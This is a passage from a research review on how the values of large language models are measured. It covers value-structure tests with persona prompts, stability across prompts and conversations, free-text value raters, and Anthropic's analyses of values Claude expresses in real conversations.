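The structure scores are all far above the roughly 17 expected for ten random points. They are also close to the earlier value-anchoring results, which would be 77 to 90 on this scale. Newer and larger models did not consistently score higher.

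Yehudai and colleagues conclude that an unprompted model is the most effective way to simulate people without a dominant value, because using its answers for this group gave the best match in six of the seven models. The evidence is weak. The average score was 82.8, compared with 81.8 when they divided the group among the ten values and 80.9 when they left it out. Also, if unprompted answers vary little and lie close to the average of the other characters, adding them hardly changes the correlations, so a good score is almost guaranteed. A direct test would compare the unprompted model's profile with the profiles of real people who have no dominant value.

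To test how values relate to behaviour, the team gave the models questionnaires about everyday habits, helping others, donating to various causes and personality. The models also played a game in which they could keep 15 shekels or give them away. The team calculated the correlation between each value and each behaviour across the simulated population, then compared the full set of correlations with results from studies of people. The match was closest for the game, at 78 on average, followed by everyday habits at 73, personality at 64, donations at 45 and helping others at 39.

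These "behaviours" are what a character says it does or would do. The models filled in the value and behaviour questionnaires in separate runs, so only the shared prompt connects a character's values to its behaviour. The human figures for the game come from only 46 students. Nearly all the results count as statistically significant, but the test treats 100 resamplings of the same answers as separate observations, which makes even small correlations look certain.

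A model with a human-like circle of values did not necessarily have human-like links between values and behaviour. Mixtral ranked second of the seven on structure and sixth on behaviour, while GPT-OSS 20B ranked last on structure and third on behaviour. Across all seven, the rank correlation between the last two columns is −0.14.

### Knowledge about values, or values

The main objection to both studies is that a model told to care about power may only be reproducing how its training text describes people who care about power. Similarly, a person asked to fill in the questionnaire as a ruthless tycoon would probably rate wealth high and tolerance low, and nobody would take those answers for the person's own values. On this view, the circle shows that the model has learned Schwartz's theory, or what people are like, but not that it has a value system.

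Models can reproduce much of the questionnaire's wording and scoring. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four psychological questionnaires, including the 40-item one for values. When an item's key word was hidden, the models supplied it correctly 57% of the time on average. They identified which of the ten values an item measures with an F1 score of 0.91, compared with about 0.1 for guessing. When asked to choose the answer that would produce a given score, they missed by an average of 0.35 points on the six-point scale, compared with 2.17 for random choices.

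Little of this requires memorising the questionnaire, because anyone who reads that a person wants to have a good time can guess that the item is about hedonism. When Han and colleagues gave models only the questionnaire's name and an item's number, the models' sentences were on average no closer to the real item than a plain definition of the value was. The study also doesn't test whether what models have learned about the questionnaire affects their normal answers.

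Llama 3.1 70B, which both studies tested, provides some evidence against memorised test material as the main explanation for the circle. If memorisation produced the circle, the models that know the tests best should have the most human-like maps. Llama 3.1 70B was among the weakest at recalling items and scoring rules across Han and colleagues' four questionnaires, yet with value anchoring it had the lowest misfit in Rozen and colleagues' table. The evidence is limited because it comes from one model and the two teams used different versions of the values questionnaire.

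It is harder to rule out that the pattern comes from knowledge of people, or simply of language. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) reports that the value dimensions can be recovered about as well from embeddings of the questionnaire's items as from human data. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Nobody had to answer the questionnaire to produce these embeddings, so much of the structure seems to lie in what the items mean.

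Simple word counts reproduce less of the human pattern. Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl ran an early test in *What does ChatGPT return about human values?* (2023). They prompted ChatGPT with definitions of values and counted the value-related words in its replies. The first dimension of the resulting map matched the theory well, with a coefficient of 0.92 out of 1, but the second reached only 0.43, and universalism was on the wrong side of the map.

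Rozen and colleagues reply that the structure emerged without instructions. They never told the models how the other eighteen values should change, and they took the anchoring phrases from a different questionnaire. They take the result as a sign that models implicitly understand how human values fit together. The lack of instructions answers the charge that the models were only following them, but anyone raising the objection already believes that models have this understanding. Yehudai and colleagues largely accept the objection. They make no claim about a model's inner states and describe its "values" as statistical patterns learned from data.

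Some of their experiments narrow down what information the models rely on. When the prompt gave only the name of a value, without its definition, the expected pattern of opposites appeared only in part, so the definitions supplied some of the structure. The definition of tradition, for instance, already mentions being humble and devout. Another experiment replaced both the name and the definition with a completed values questionnaire. GPT-OSS 120B's score for matching the human links between values and behaviour then rose slightly, from 65.6 to 67.6, while Flan-T5-XXL's fell from 61.8 to 18.2. Some models can thus use knowledge of people to infer from a set of answers what kind of person gave them and predict what else that person would say.

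*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) reports a circular arrangement of values in a model's internal activations. This arrangement could reflect what the model knows about human values rather than values of its own, since that knowledge would also have to be stored inside the model.

Evidence that a model has its own value system would have to come from answers it gives without playing a character. Researchers could vary the situation instead of the character, then check whether the model's rating of tradition falls whenever its rating of stimulation rises. The 625 situations that Zhang and colleagues gave to 106 models would suit this test, but their conversion of survey questions into values is too unreliable to map how the values relate to each other.

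## How stable a value profile is across prompts, roles and conversations

When psychologists treat one completed questionnaire as a lasting profile, they assume that the person would have answered in much the same way after an unrelated conversation, such as one about chess. This assumption needs testing for language models, because their answers depend on the whole prompt, including the conversation so far. The results of such tests vary with what changes between two rounds of questions and with how researchers measure stability.

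### Two measures of stability

Psychologists usually give the same people a questionnaire twice, often years apart, and correlate the results. With models, researchers compare two contexts instead of two dates. Let *x*(*i*, *v*, *c*) be the score of respondent *i* on value *v* in context *c*.

*Rank-order stability* shows how far several respondents, or several characters that a model plays, keep their order on one value:

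*R*(*v*) = correlation across respondents *i* between *x*(*i*, *v*, *c*₁) and *x*(*i*, *v*, *c*₂)

*Ipsative stability* shows how far one respondent keeps the same order among its own values:

*I*(*i*) = correlation across values *v* between *x*(*i*, *v*, *c*₁) and *x*(*i*, *v*, *c*₂)

Both are Spearman correlations. Without ties, each equals 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of things ranked and *d* is the difference between a thing's two ranks. A complete reversal of the order gives −1.

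In this invented example, a model plays three characters, who answer once after a chat about grammar and once after a joke:

| Invented character | Benevolence | Tradition | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 5.6, then 5.1 | 3.9, then 3.6 | 1.8, then 1.5 |
| Ben | 5.4, then 5.3 | 3.7, then 3.8 | 1.5, then 1.7 |
| Cleo | 5.2, then 5.5 | 3.5, then 3.4 | 1.3, then 1.2 |

All three characters put benevolence first and power last in both conversations, so each has an ipsative stability of 1. But Ada goes from the most benevolent of the three to the least, and Cleo does the opposite, which gives benevolence a rank-order stability of −1. Tradition and power each have a rank-order stability of 0.5. The average across the three values is therefore 0, so on average the differences between characters don't last from one conversation to the next.

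Neither measure detects a change in level, since both stay at 1 if every answer rises by one point. Order can also look unstable when the differences being ranked are small. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, ranks models under different ways of asking for a decision. It reports an agreement of 0.686, where 1 means identical rankings, and concludes that rankings largely hold across contexts. It compares this result with an earlier study of nine models, which found an agreement of 0.66 but concluded that rankings do not hold. The models in the earlier study typically differed by only 0.3 percentage points, so tiny changes could reorder them.

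### Characters in conversation

Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) describe *Stick to your Role!* as the first study of value stability in language models. They gave the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire to 21 models from six families: Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral, Phi, Qwen and GPT-3.5. A second copy of each model played a human user, whose opening message set one of five topics (grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess). After three more messages, the tested model answered one item. The team asked each item separately at that same point in the conversation, so earlier answers could not affect later ones.

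In some tests the model played 60 characters from Tolkien's books or 50 famous people, and in others it had no character. The table gives some of the results, with figures that the team took from two long-term studies of people:

| Respondents | Rank-order stability (Tolkien characters, or people) | Ipsative stability (no character, or people) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.43 | 0.84 |
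| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| People from age 10 to 12 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| People from age 20 to 28 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

Mixtral did somewhat better with famous people, at 0.50, but no model reached the human figures for rank-order stability. Kovač and colleagues point out that the comparison favours the models, because the people had years to change and the models only switched topic. A low score is therefore evidence that a model's values are less stable than a person's, but Mixtral's 0.84 does not show that its values are as stable.

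The 0.84 stability figure also doesn't show whether the profile would stay stable if the order of the answer options changed, because the team calculated stability separately for each of the 50 orders it used. Random differences between conversations affect the results too, since the models wrote most of each conversation themselves. Comparing two separate chats about grammar would show how much stability to expect when the topic stays the same.

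As conversations grew longer, the characters drifted towards a shared value profile and became harder to tell apart. Mixtral's rank-order stability with Tolkien characters fell from 0.42 after 3 messages to 0.16 after 43, while its ipsative stability hardly changed. The team suspects that instruction tuning pulls every character towards the same helpful assistant.

The stability of the characters' choices depended on the task. The highest rank-order stability was 0.31 when Tolkien's characters decided how many coins to give beggars, and 0.16 when they found a bag and could steal or return it. The famous people's choices were more stable when they planned time for religious practice, at up to 0.68, which is higher than the best result for their questionnaire answers.

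Developers have since replaced all 21 models. The same research group, the Flowers Team, extends the test to newer ones, such as Microsoft's Phi-4, in its *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard*. The leaderboard's version is more demanding because each of the 50 characters has a different conversation, and some conversations start from Reddit posts. Yehudai and colleagues found that a prompt can give characters clearly different profiles in newer models, including Qwen3 235B. Those characters answered without a long conversation beforehand, so the results don't show whether newer models still drift as Kovač and colleagues found.

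### Paraphrases, topics, formats and languages

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, found models' values more stable, but they tested smaller changes. They used about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, written by GPT-4 and checked by the researchers. They compared a model's answers across paraphrases of a question, related questions on the same topic, multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and versions in English, Chinese, German and Japanese.

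The paper's inconsistency score is 0 when all answers match and about 0.46 when they split evenly between full support and full opposition. Across related questions, 84 people averaged 0.29 and the tuned version of Llama 3 70B averaged 0.19. The paper concludes that large models are about as consistent as people, or more so, but it has human figures only for paraphrases and related questions. Llama 3's consistency varied widely by topic, with scores of about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights. Most models were somewhat less consistent when they wrote arguments than when they chose an option.

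The inconsistency score uses a model's probabilities but a person's single answer to each wording of a question, which weakens the comparison between them. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 60% for one wording and 40% for another has an inconsistency of only about 0.07. A person who is equally undecided, and happens to say yes to one wording and no to the other, scores 0.46.

The same point helps explain conflicting findings about instruction tuning. Moore and colleagues found base models more consistent than tuned ones, whereas every tuned model in Kovač and colleagues' tests had higher ipsative stability than its base version. Kovač and colleagues scored only the most probable answer. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) measured both the top answer and the probabilities. It found that most base models changed their top answer more often than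 tuned models did, although the base models' probabilities moved less. When a base model's probabilities stay near 50%, even a small shift can change its top answer.

Moore and colleagues also tested whether naming a value shifts a model's answers. They added a single value name, such as "universalism", to items from the 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. If this worked as intended, naming the value an item measures would shift the answer more than naming an unrelated value. It usually shifted the answer less, so the researchers conclude that models are not steerable to Schwartz's values.

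The test may account for part of this result, because it measures how much a value name raises the probability of the answer the model gives once the name is added. Suppose a model already gives "very much like me" a probability of 90% on an item about benevolence. Adding the word "benevolence" can raise this by at most 10 percentage points, while adding "power", from the other side of the circle, could shift most of the probability to a different answer. A model that represented the circle perfectly would then fail the test. In later experiments, fuller prompts that asked a model to answer as someone committed to a value shifted whole profiles in the expected pattern. The null result therefore applies to bare value names and is weak evidence about prompts in general.

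### Changes that should make no difference

Several newer studies have changed only how a question is presented. Shen, Singh and colleagues gave 206 questions from the World Values Survey to open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They varied the prompt style, reversed the options, and replaced labels such as A and B with numbers. They read the answers from the probability of the option's label, the probability of its full text, and the model's written replies.

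All three methods gave noticeably different answers when the presentation changed, though larger models were steadier. In some cases, more than half of the answers changed just because the probability was read for "A" without the space that the model would normally put before it. Scoring the full text of the option was the most stable method on average, but its formula itself makes changes in probability smaller. It averages over all the tokens in an option, and most of these are nearly certain once the label is given. For a four-token option, label probabilities of 90% and 10% would become roughly 63% and 37%. Shen, Singh and colleagues warn against valuing stability alone, since a method that gave every option the same probability would be perfectly stable but meaningless.

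Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025), in *QSTN*, report that reversing the answer options left 69% of survey answers completely unchanged for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 50% for Llama 3.3 70B and 8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Paraphrasing the question left 55%, 66% and 16% unchanged, respectively. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of these models, chose the same option more than 20 times as often when it came last in the list as when it came first.

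Models might simply be sensitive to presentation on every kind of question. To check this, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared questions about facts with questions about beliefs and values in four model families. With the temperature at 0, they calculated for each question the share of prompt versions that produced the model's most common answer:

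| Change to the prompt | Questions with a correct answer | Questions about beliefs and values |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Labels of the options | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Average | 0.849 | 0.787 |

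The high figures for rewording fit Moore and colleagues' results, although here the paraphrases changed the instruction rather than the question. The figures for option order are harder to interpret because the team may have compared letters rather than the answers behind them. In that case, a model that always chose the same answer would look inconsistent, because shuffling gives that answer a new letter. The score of 0.485 on questions with a correct answer is low enough to make this a real possibility. Without option order, the averages are 0.910 for questions with a correct answer and 0.863 for questions about beliefs, so answers about beliefs are still less stable, but by less than 5 percentage points.

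Changing the direction of a rating scale can have as much effect as deliberately steering a model. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, tested six small open models on a 30-item questionnaire about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They planned four conditions, presenting the items one at a time or all together, with 1 as either the lowest or the highest rating. They dropped the two conditions that presented all items together because only Gemma 4 gave usable answers in both scale directions, and it did not do so for every item.

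In the remaining half, they measured each model's squared distance from the average of 1,282 Norwegians, allowing for how much people vary. The average person in such a sample has a squared distance of about 5, so Gemma 4, at 5.42, was already near the ordinary range of individual Norwegians. Reversing the scale roughly halved the distance, from 5.42 to 2.80 for Gemma 4 and from 8.98 to 4.42 for Qwen3 14B. Giving three models a short description of a typical Norwegian respondent brought them 44% to 77% closer to the average, while adding a steering vector to their internal activations flattened or distorted their profiles.

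Andersen and Dichas also used two control items with obvious answers to check whether models were responding to the content. Qwen3 8B passed with a probability of 99% on the normal scale but only 30% on the reversed one, which suggests that it was following the numbers and ignoring their labels. When given the description of a Norwegian respondent, it passed about 98% of the time even on the reversed scale. Three other models failed on both scales, but their average scores looked human because their answers were near the middle of the human range. Without the control items, those models might have seemed the most human-like of the six.

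### Noise, format and meaningful context

Sampling noise is the easiest source of change to handle, because researchers can average many runs or use the model's probabilities directly, as Andersen and Dichas did.

Repeating a prompt does not remove the effects of irrelevant formatting. A model that favours the last option will favour it in all 300 runs, and the small variation between runs will make the result look precise. Researchers have to vary the order, labels and wording, then report how much the profile changes. Averaging results from a normal and a reversed scale helps only if the model's bias is equally strong in both directions, which Andersen and Dichas acknowledge they could not confirm.

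Meaningful context can give a model a good reason to change its answers, whereas an earlier chess move should not affect them. Suppose someone deciding whether to leave a secure job to start a business mentions that they have a sick child and no savings. A model that then gives more weight to security is using relevant information. People's priorities also vary with the setting, so differences across the 625 situations in which Zhang and colleagues tested models aren't necessarily errors. A model should also answer differently when it is asked to play Sauron.

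Changing the type of test can reorder a value profile even more than rewording a questionnaire. *STONIC* (2026) compares four measurement methods, each covering between 14 and 34 models. Conformity ranked ninth of ten values under one method and first under another, and the two rankings correlate at only about 0.10. The groups of models differed in size, which may explain part of the difference. Under the method that ranked conformity first, all ten scores were within 0.05 of each other, so their order means little.

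A careful study should test every combination of situation and format several times. With 4 situations, 6 formats and 5 runs, for example, a model would complete 120 questionnaires. The researchers could then check whether changing the situation shifts the profile more than reversing the order of the options within one situation. If it doesn't, they have no good reason to attribute the shift to the situation.

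Researchers should also publish the full prompts, the temperature, the number of refusals and the results for each format. Kamal and colleagues recommend reporting wording changes separately from layout changes, because they indicate different faults. Researchers should also state the exact model version, since Ye and colleagues report that value profiles change between versions. They should include scores with any rankings, so that readers can see whether first and second place are a full point apart or almost tied.

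## Values read from free text and from real conversations

Researchers can also measure a model's values by letting it write freely, as it does for its users, and having a second language model, called a *value rater*, judge which values the text expresses. This avoids the format problems of questionnaires, such as answers that change when the rating scale is reversed, but the rater's own mistakes end up in the value profile.

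### How a value rater works

The simplest rater is an ordinary chatbot prompted for the task. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, a study of political texts, Yeste and Rosso (2026) give a model the names of Schwartz's nineteen values, a one-line definition of each, and a sentence to judge. The model lists the values the sentence expresses or answers "none".

A longer text can support a value in one place and oppose it in another. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, therefore split the text first. Their method is called Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV). GPT-3.5 Turbo breaks the text into short statements, each of which should express one view and make sense on its own. ValueLlama, a version of Llama 3 8B that the team trained for this purpose, then compares each statement with each value. It estimates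 how likely the statement is to be relevant to the value, and how likely it is to support or oppose it. The score is

*w* = P(supports) − P(opposes)

The method counts this score only if the probability of relevance is above 50% and the statement is not neutral. A person's or model's score on a value is the average over all the statements that count. Here is an invented example, in which a chatbot advises someone who wants to leave a secure job:

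| Invented statement | Value | Relevant | Supports | Opposes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A steady income protects your family. | security | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.02 | +0.88 |
| Fear of losing a salary shouldn't decide this. | security | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 | −0.60 |
| Your own business would let you make the decisions. | self-direction | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.01 | +0.93 |
| The bank opens at nine. | security | 0.10 | – | – | not counted |

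The advice scores 0.14 on security and 0.93 on self-direction. Repeating the same point twenty times would leave the self-direction score at 0.93, because averaging ignores how often a value comes up. The score therefore measures whether a text supports or opposes a value, not how important the value is to the writer.

The team tested ValueLlama on 200 questionnaire items about 50 values held out of the training data. ValueLlama judged relevance correctly in 90.0% of cases and direction in 91.5%, compared with 79.8% and 87.5% for GPT-4 Turbo. Since 146 of the items supported their value, always answering "supports" would have been right about direction 73% of the time. Questionnaire items are also much clearer than most sentences in a blog or a chat.

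### Tests on bloggers and on 17 models

Ye and colleagues first applied GPV to 791 blogs. In 86.6% of cases, the score for a single statement agreed with the blogger's overall score on that value, which they take as a sign of stability. But most statements support the value they concern, regardless of who writes them. The average score for achievement was 0.757 for men and 0.725 for women. If every statement scored either +1 or −1, an average of 0.75 would mean that 87.5% of statements were positive. Much of the agreement could therefore arise even if all the bloggers had the same values.

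The team also compared GPV with an established dictionary method, which counts words associated with each value. For the four broad groups of values, the two methods' scores for the same group correlated at only 0.04 to 0.09. With 791 blogs, a correlation has to reach about 0.07 to be distinguishable from chance, and only the one for self-enhancement did. The researchers call the correlations weak but in line with theory, and they give an example of the dictionary's errors. When a schoolchild writes that a classmate's goal is to become a pilot, the dictionary method counts "goal" as evidence of the writer's own self-direction. This is a fair criticism of the dictionary, but GPV's weak correlation with a flawed measure can't show that GPV itself is accurate.

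Better evidence comes from differences between men and women. Earlier surveys found that men give more priority to power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction, and women to benevolence and universalism. The GPV scores differed in the expected direction on all seven values, though by no more than 0.06. The order of the values is less convincing. Both sexes scored higher on power than on security, and men scored higher on power than on universalism, whereas power ranks near the bottom in questionnaires almost everywhere. This may be because bloggers are unusual people, but it could also be because GPV measures approval rather than priority.

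The team wrote questions designed to bring out the values of language models and rated the free-form answers of 17 models. It compared the results with those from ordinary questionnaires and from ValueBench, a benchmark derived from questionnaire items. One test used pairs of values from different theories that should correlate, such as Hofstede's individualism and Schwartz's self-direction. Another used the value scores to predict which models did better on a safety benchmark.

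| Method | Average correlation between matching values | Accuracy in predicting safety |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 0.21 | 56.7% |
| ValueBench | −0.01 | 67.8% |
| GPV | 0.57 | 85.6% |

With GPV, the correlations between Schwartz's values also fit his circle more closely. With the other two methods, nearly all the correlations were positive, because some models agreed more than others with everything. Centring the scores did not restore the expected pattern.

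Some of GPV's advantage may come from the rater. The researchers suggest that ValueLlama has learned how values relate to each other and uses this knowledge to produce coherent scores. If so, the circle in the results could come from ValueLlama rather than from the 17 models. The safety comparison also favours GPV, because it rated responses to 100 prompts from the safety benchmark's own data. A model that answers dangerous requests will probably have both a worse safety score and a different value profile. The questionnaires had to predict safety from answers about unrelated matters.

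### How often raters name the right value

In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognise Schwartz's ten values in 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each value. They ran 21 models and excluded one from the main analysis because it often failed to give a usable answer. Each model ranked the three values that best fitted each text. The first choice was correct in 68.3% of cases, and the correct value was among the three in 89.2%, compared with 10% and 30% for random guessing. The best model, Gemma 4 26B, had a first-choice accuracy of 85.9%.

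"Correct" here means that the model agreed with the labels chosen by ValueLlama and GPT-4.1 mini. Twelve people then checked the texts, two for each text. At least one of the two chose the same label in 95% of cases, but both did so in only 61%. The two people agreed with each other 62.4% of the time. Some of the models' errors are therefore on texts that reasonable readers label differently, though accuracy rose only to 70.6% on the texts where both people had confirmed the label. The annotators also had definitions and examples of the values, while the models received only their names.

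Accuracy on ordinary text is probably lower, because the test consists of unusually clear examples. ValueLlama and GPT-4.1 mini both labelled 43,165 candidate texts but agreed on only 14,516, about a third, though GPT-4.1 mini could also answer that a text expressed no value. The researchers then chose the highest-scoring texts from those 14,516 for the test.

About half of the errors (50.9%) confused neighbours on the circle, roughly twice the share expected if each model had distributed its wrong labels at random. Only 6.4% confused opposites. Several of the most common confusions went mainly in one direction:

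| Correct value | Mistaken for | Share of texts | Share in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

The models often mislabelled a demand for fair treatment of everyone as kindness to particular people. They tended to label texts about following a rule as being about the safety that the rule provides. They also commonly mistook achievement for self-direction, though the two values are not neighbours.

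Confusing neighbouring values can affect a study's conclusions in two ways. If a rater mixes up universalism and benevolence, the scores for the two values will rise and fall together more than they should, and a map of the correlations will place them side by side, which looks like support for Schwartz's circle. The errors also don't cancel out in a value profile. Across the 20 models, they raised the share of texts labelled as openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and lowered the share for conservation by 3.0.

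The results also depend on which model rates the texts. Qwen2.5 Coder 14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. SOLAR 10.7B labelled 71% of the hedonism texts as stimulation, while Granite 3.3 8B labelled 66% of the stimulation texts as hedonism. If one researcher rated a chatbot with SOLAR and another rated it with Granite, they could reach opposite conclusions about whether it prefers pleasure or excitement.

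Yeste and Rosso's test uses material closer to everyday text, 14,569 sentences from news articles and political manifestos. Annotators found no value in about half of them. The models had to identify which of the nineteen narrower values, if any, each sentence expressed. Scores are F1 (at most 1), averaged over all nineteen values so that rare ones count as much as common ones. Given only the sentence, Gemma 3 12B scored 0.198, Qwen2.5 72B 0.215 and Mistral Large 0.208. DeBERTa, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on 44,758 labelled sentences, scored 0.260.

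Adding the whole document helped DeBERTa but lowered the scores of the three chatbots, by as much as 0.044 for Qwen. Adding two short passages from a set of definitions and guidelines helped every model a little. To check why, Yeste and Rosso replaced these passages with random ones from the same set. Gemma lost most of the improvement, so its improvement depended on definitions relevant to the sentence. DeBERTa kept most of it, apparently because training with any of the definitions taught it what the labels mean.

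Even with this help, the best score was 0.314, and no method reached 0.18 on humility, independent thought or avoiding offence to others. The three chatbots date from 2024 and early 2025, and their prompts included no worked examples, so current models with better prompts may do better. They would still need to be checked for mistaking the topic of a sentence for a value it expresses. For a sentence about handling irregular migration, DeBERTa correctly identified respect for rules, but it wrongly added societal security after receiving a passage about that value.

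### What Claude expresses in real conversations

Researchers usually have to invent questions that bring out a model's values, but a company with a popular chatbot can study what its users really ask. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) did this in *Values in the Wild* at Anthropic, which develops Claude. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude had to make subjective judgments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the model in 91% of the original sample.

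The researchers had another copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each conversation and describe the values in Claude's replies in one to four words each, instead of starting from Schwartz's list. This rater looked for values that Claude supported, introduced or implied by the way it handled a request. If a user complained about a job that didn't suit them and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the rater could record "personal agency". Software and then the researchers sorted the resulting 3,307 different terms into five categories. Practical values such as efficiency made up 31.4% of all mentions, values about knowledge 22.2%, social values 21.4%, protective values 13.9% and personal values 11.1%.

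The most common terms were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Other terms depended heavily on the subject. Claude tended to express "healthy boundaries" in advice about relationships and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events.

Huang and colleagues say that every value in Schwartz's theory seems to have an equivalent in their list, but that more than half of the mentions of values concern practical matters or knowledge, which theories like his mostly leave out. This is partly because the researchers count as a value any consideration of what is good or right that guides a reply, including clarity and thoroughness. Schwartz would probably regard these as qualities of good work rather than goals in life.

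How often a value appears doesn't show how highly Claude prioritizes it either. Helpfulness appears so often because nearly everyone asks Claude for help, while harm prevention appears mostly when someone asks for something harmful. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in only 3.0% of conversations, but these may be better evidence of its priorities than the many conversations in which no values conflicted.

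Six reviewers checked the rater on 80 conversations and accepted its list of Claude's values in 98.8% of cases. That is far above the accuracy in Chetvergov and colleagues' study, but the test was easier. The reviewers saw the rater's answers and judged whether these covered what they would have said themselves, while the annotators of the Russian texts had to choose a label without seeing anyone else's. Huang and colleagues also did not measure how much their reviewers agreed with each other.

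The reviewers had trouble deciding whose values were expressed in texts that Claude wrote on request, such as the religious devotion in a prayer. The researchers counted these values as Claude's because they guide what it writes. A profile made this way reflects users' requests as well as Claude's own tendencies.

### Four axes from 309,815 conversations

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* reduced the more than three thousand terms to four axes, because there were too many to compare one by one. The researchers first merged terms with similar meanings by hand, which left 339 values. They then sampled 309,815 conversations about subjective tasks, divided equally among three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, or roughly 5,000 for each combination of model and language. For each conversation, Claude marked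 each of the 339 values as present or absent.

The next step, dimension reduction, looks for labels that tend to occur together. Suppose that warm replies are often encouraging too, but that rigorous replies are seldom either. A single number that rises with the first two labels and falls with the third then preserves much of the information in all three. The four numbers that captured the most variation became the axes:

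| One end | Other end |
|---|---|
| Deference: accommodating what the user wants | Caution: guarding against risk and harm |
| Warmth: encouragement and positive framing | Rigor: accuracy and precision |
| Depth: nuance and explanation | Brevity: doing only what the user asked |
| Candor: openness about uncertainty | Execution: a polished, confident result |

The researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. For example, if Claude is always careful about medical questions, a conversation shouldn't count as especially cautious just because it is about medicine.

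Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards deference, warmth and brevity, and Opus 4.7 towards caution, rigor and depth. Opus 4.6 was brief and deferential like Sonnet 4.6 but leaned towards rigor. The largest published gap, 0.38 standard deviations, is between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on deference versus caution. If the positions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than one with Sonnet 4.6 about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Users could notice this difference over many conversations but could hardly identify the model from one.

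Claude's responses differed most between languages in warmth and candor. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. It was most deferential in Arabic, most cautious in English, most candid in Dutch and most focused on execution in Indonesian. In Anthropic's example, two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might come away with different ideas of how good it is. The researchers don't know how much of the difference comes from uneven training data and how much from Claude following different conversational norms, some of which users may want.

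The four axes capture about 15% of the variation that remains after the controls, according to The Decoder's news report on the study, *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. Any four axes would capture only 1.2% if all 339 labels varied independently and equally. Because the four axes miss the other 85%, two conversations with the same four scores can express quite different values.

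Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels and was also one of the three models under study. It might detect warmth more readily when the warmth resembles its own, or miss it in languages it handles less well. Anthropic checked for the language problem with 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule it out completely. The company also says the results match how its staff and users describe the models. The Decoder notes that this is not an independent check, because some of those descriptions come from Anthropic itself.

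### Axes from data and axes from a theory

Schwartz's axes and Anthropic's both have a named orientation at each end, but his summarise how people differ, while Anthropic's summarise how conversations differ. Schwartz explains the opposition between the two ends by a conflict between goals. On Anthropic's axes, warmth and rigor could end up at opposite ends because a model has to choose between them, or because people who want comfort seldom want a fact check. The controls only partly rule out the second explanation. The Decoder reports that depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, as could candor and execution, so the ends of those two axes aren't true opposites.

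Starting from the data suits a chatbot because the resulting values can include accuracy and brevity, which have no obvious place among Schwartz's ten. But the axes depend on the models, languages and users in the sample. Another company that repeated the procedure might get four different axes and would then have no common scale for comparing its chatbot with Claude. A theory fixes the list of values beforehand, so researchers can compare a model with other models and with people, and can test the theory's predictions. For example, finding out whether Claude's warmth in Hindi resembles the values of Hindi speakers would require a measure that works for both.

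Users choose which model to use and which language to write in, and neither kind of axis corrects for this. People who pick Opus 4.7 may have harder problems, write longer messages or dislike flattery. Anthropic's controls cover only the values that users express. If other differences remain, some of the caution that the study attributes to Opus 4.7 may come from its users.

Random assignment would solve this for models: Anthropic could send each new conversation to one of the three by chance. It can't assign people a native language, but it could translate the same requests into twenty languages and compare the replies. (The 800 translated conversations tested the rater rather than how Claude replies.)

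Anthropic has also used the list of 3,307 values in a more controlled study. Its researchers wrote scenarios in which a model can't easily satisfy two of the values at once, such as helping a user and protecting someone else, and gave them to twelve models from several companies. Every model got the same scenarios, so differences between users can't explain why the models' answers differed. But the researchers chose the conflicts, so the study doesn't measure how often models face such conflicts in ordinary use.

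## Whether questionnaire answers predict what models advise and do

The value profile drawn from a model's questionnaire answers is useful only if it helps predict what the model does outside the questionnaire. If it does, a model whose answers put self-direction well above security should be fairly willing to support a user who wants to leave a steady job. Researchers have compared profiles with how models rate ready-made replies, how likely they are to write those replies, which actions they choose in dilemmas, what they advise in their own words and what they do with software tools.

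### Everyday replies linked to people's values

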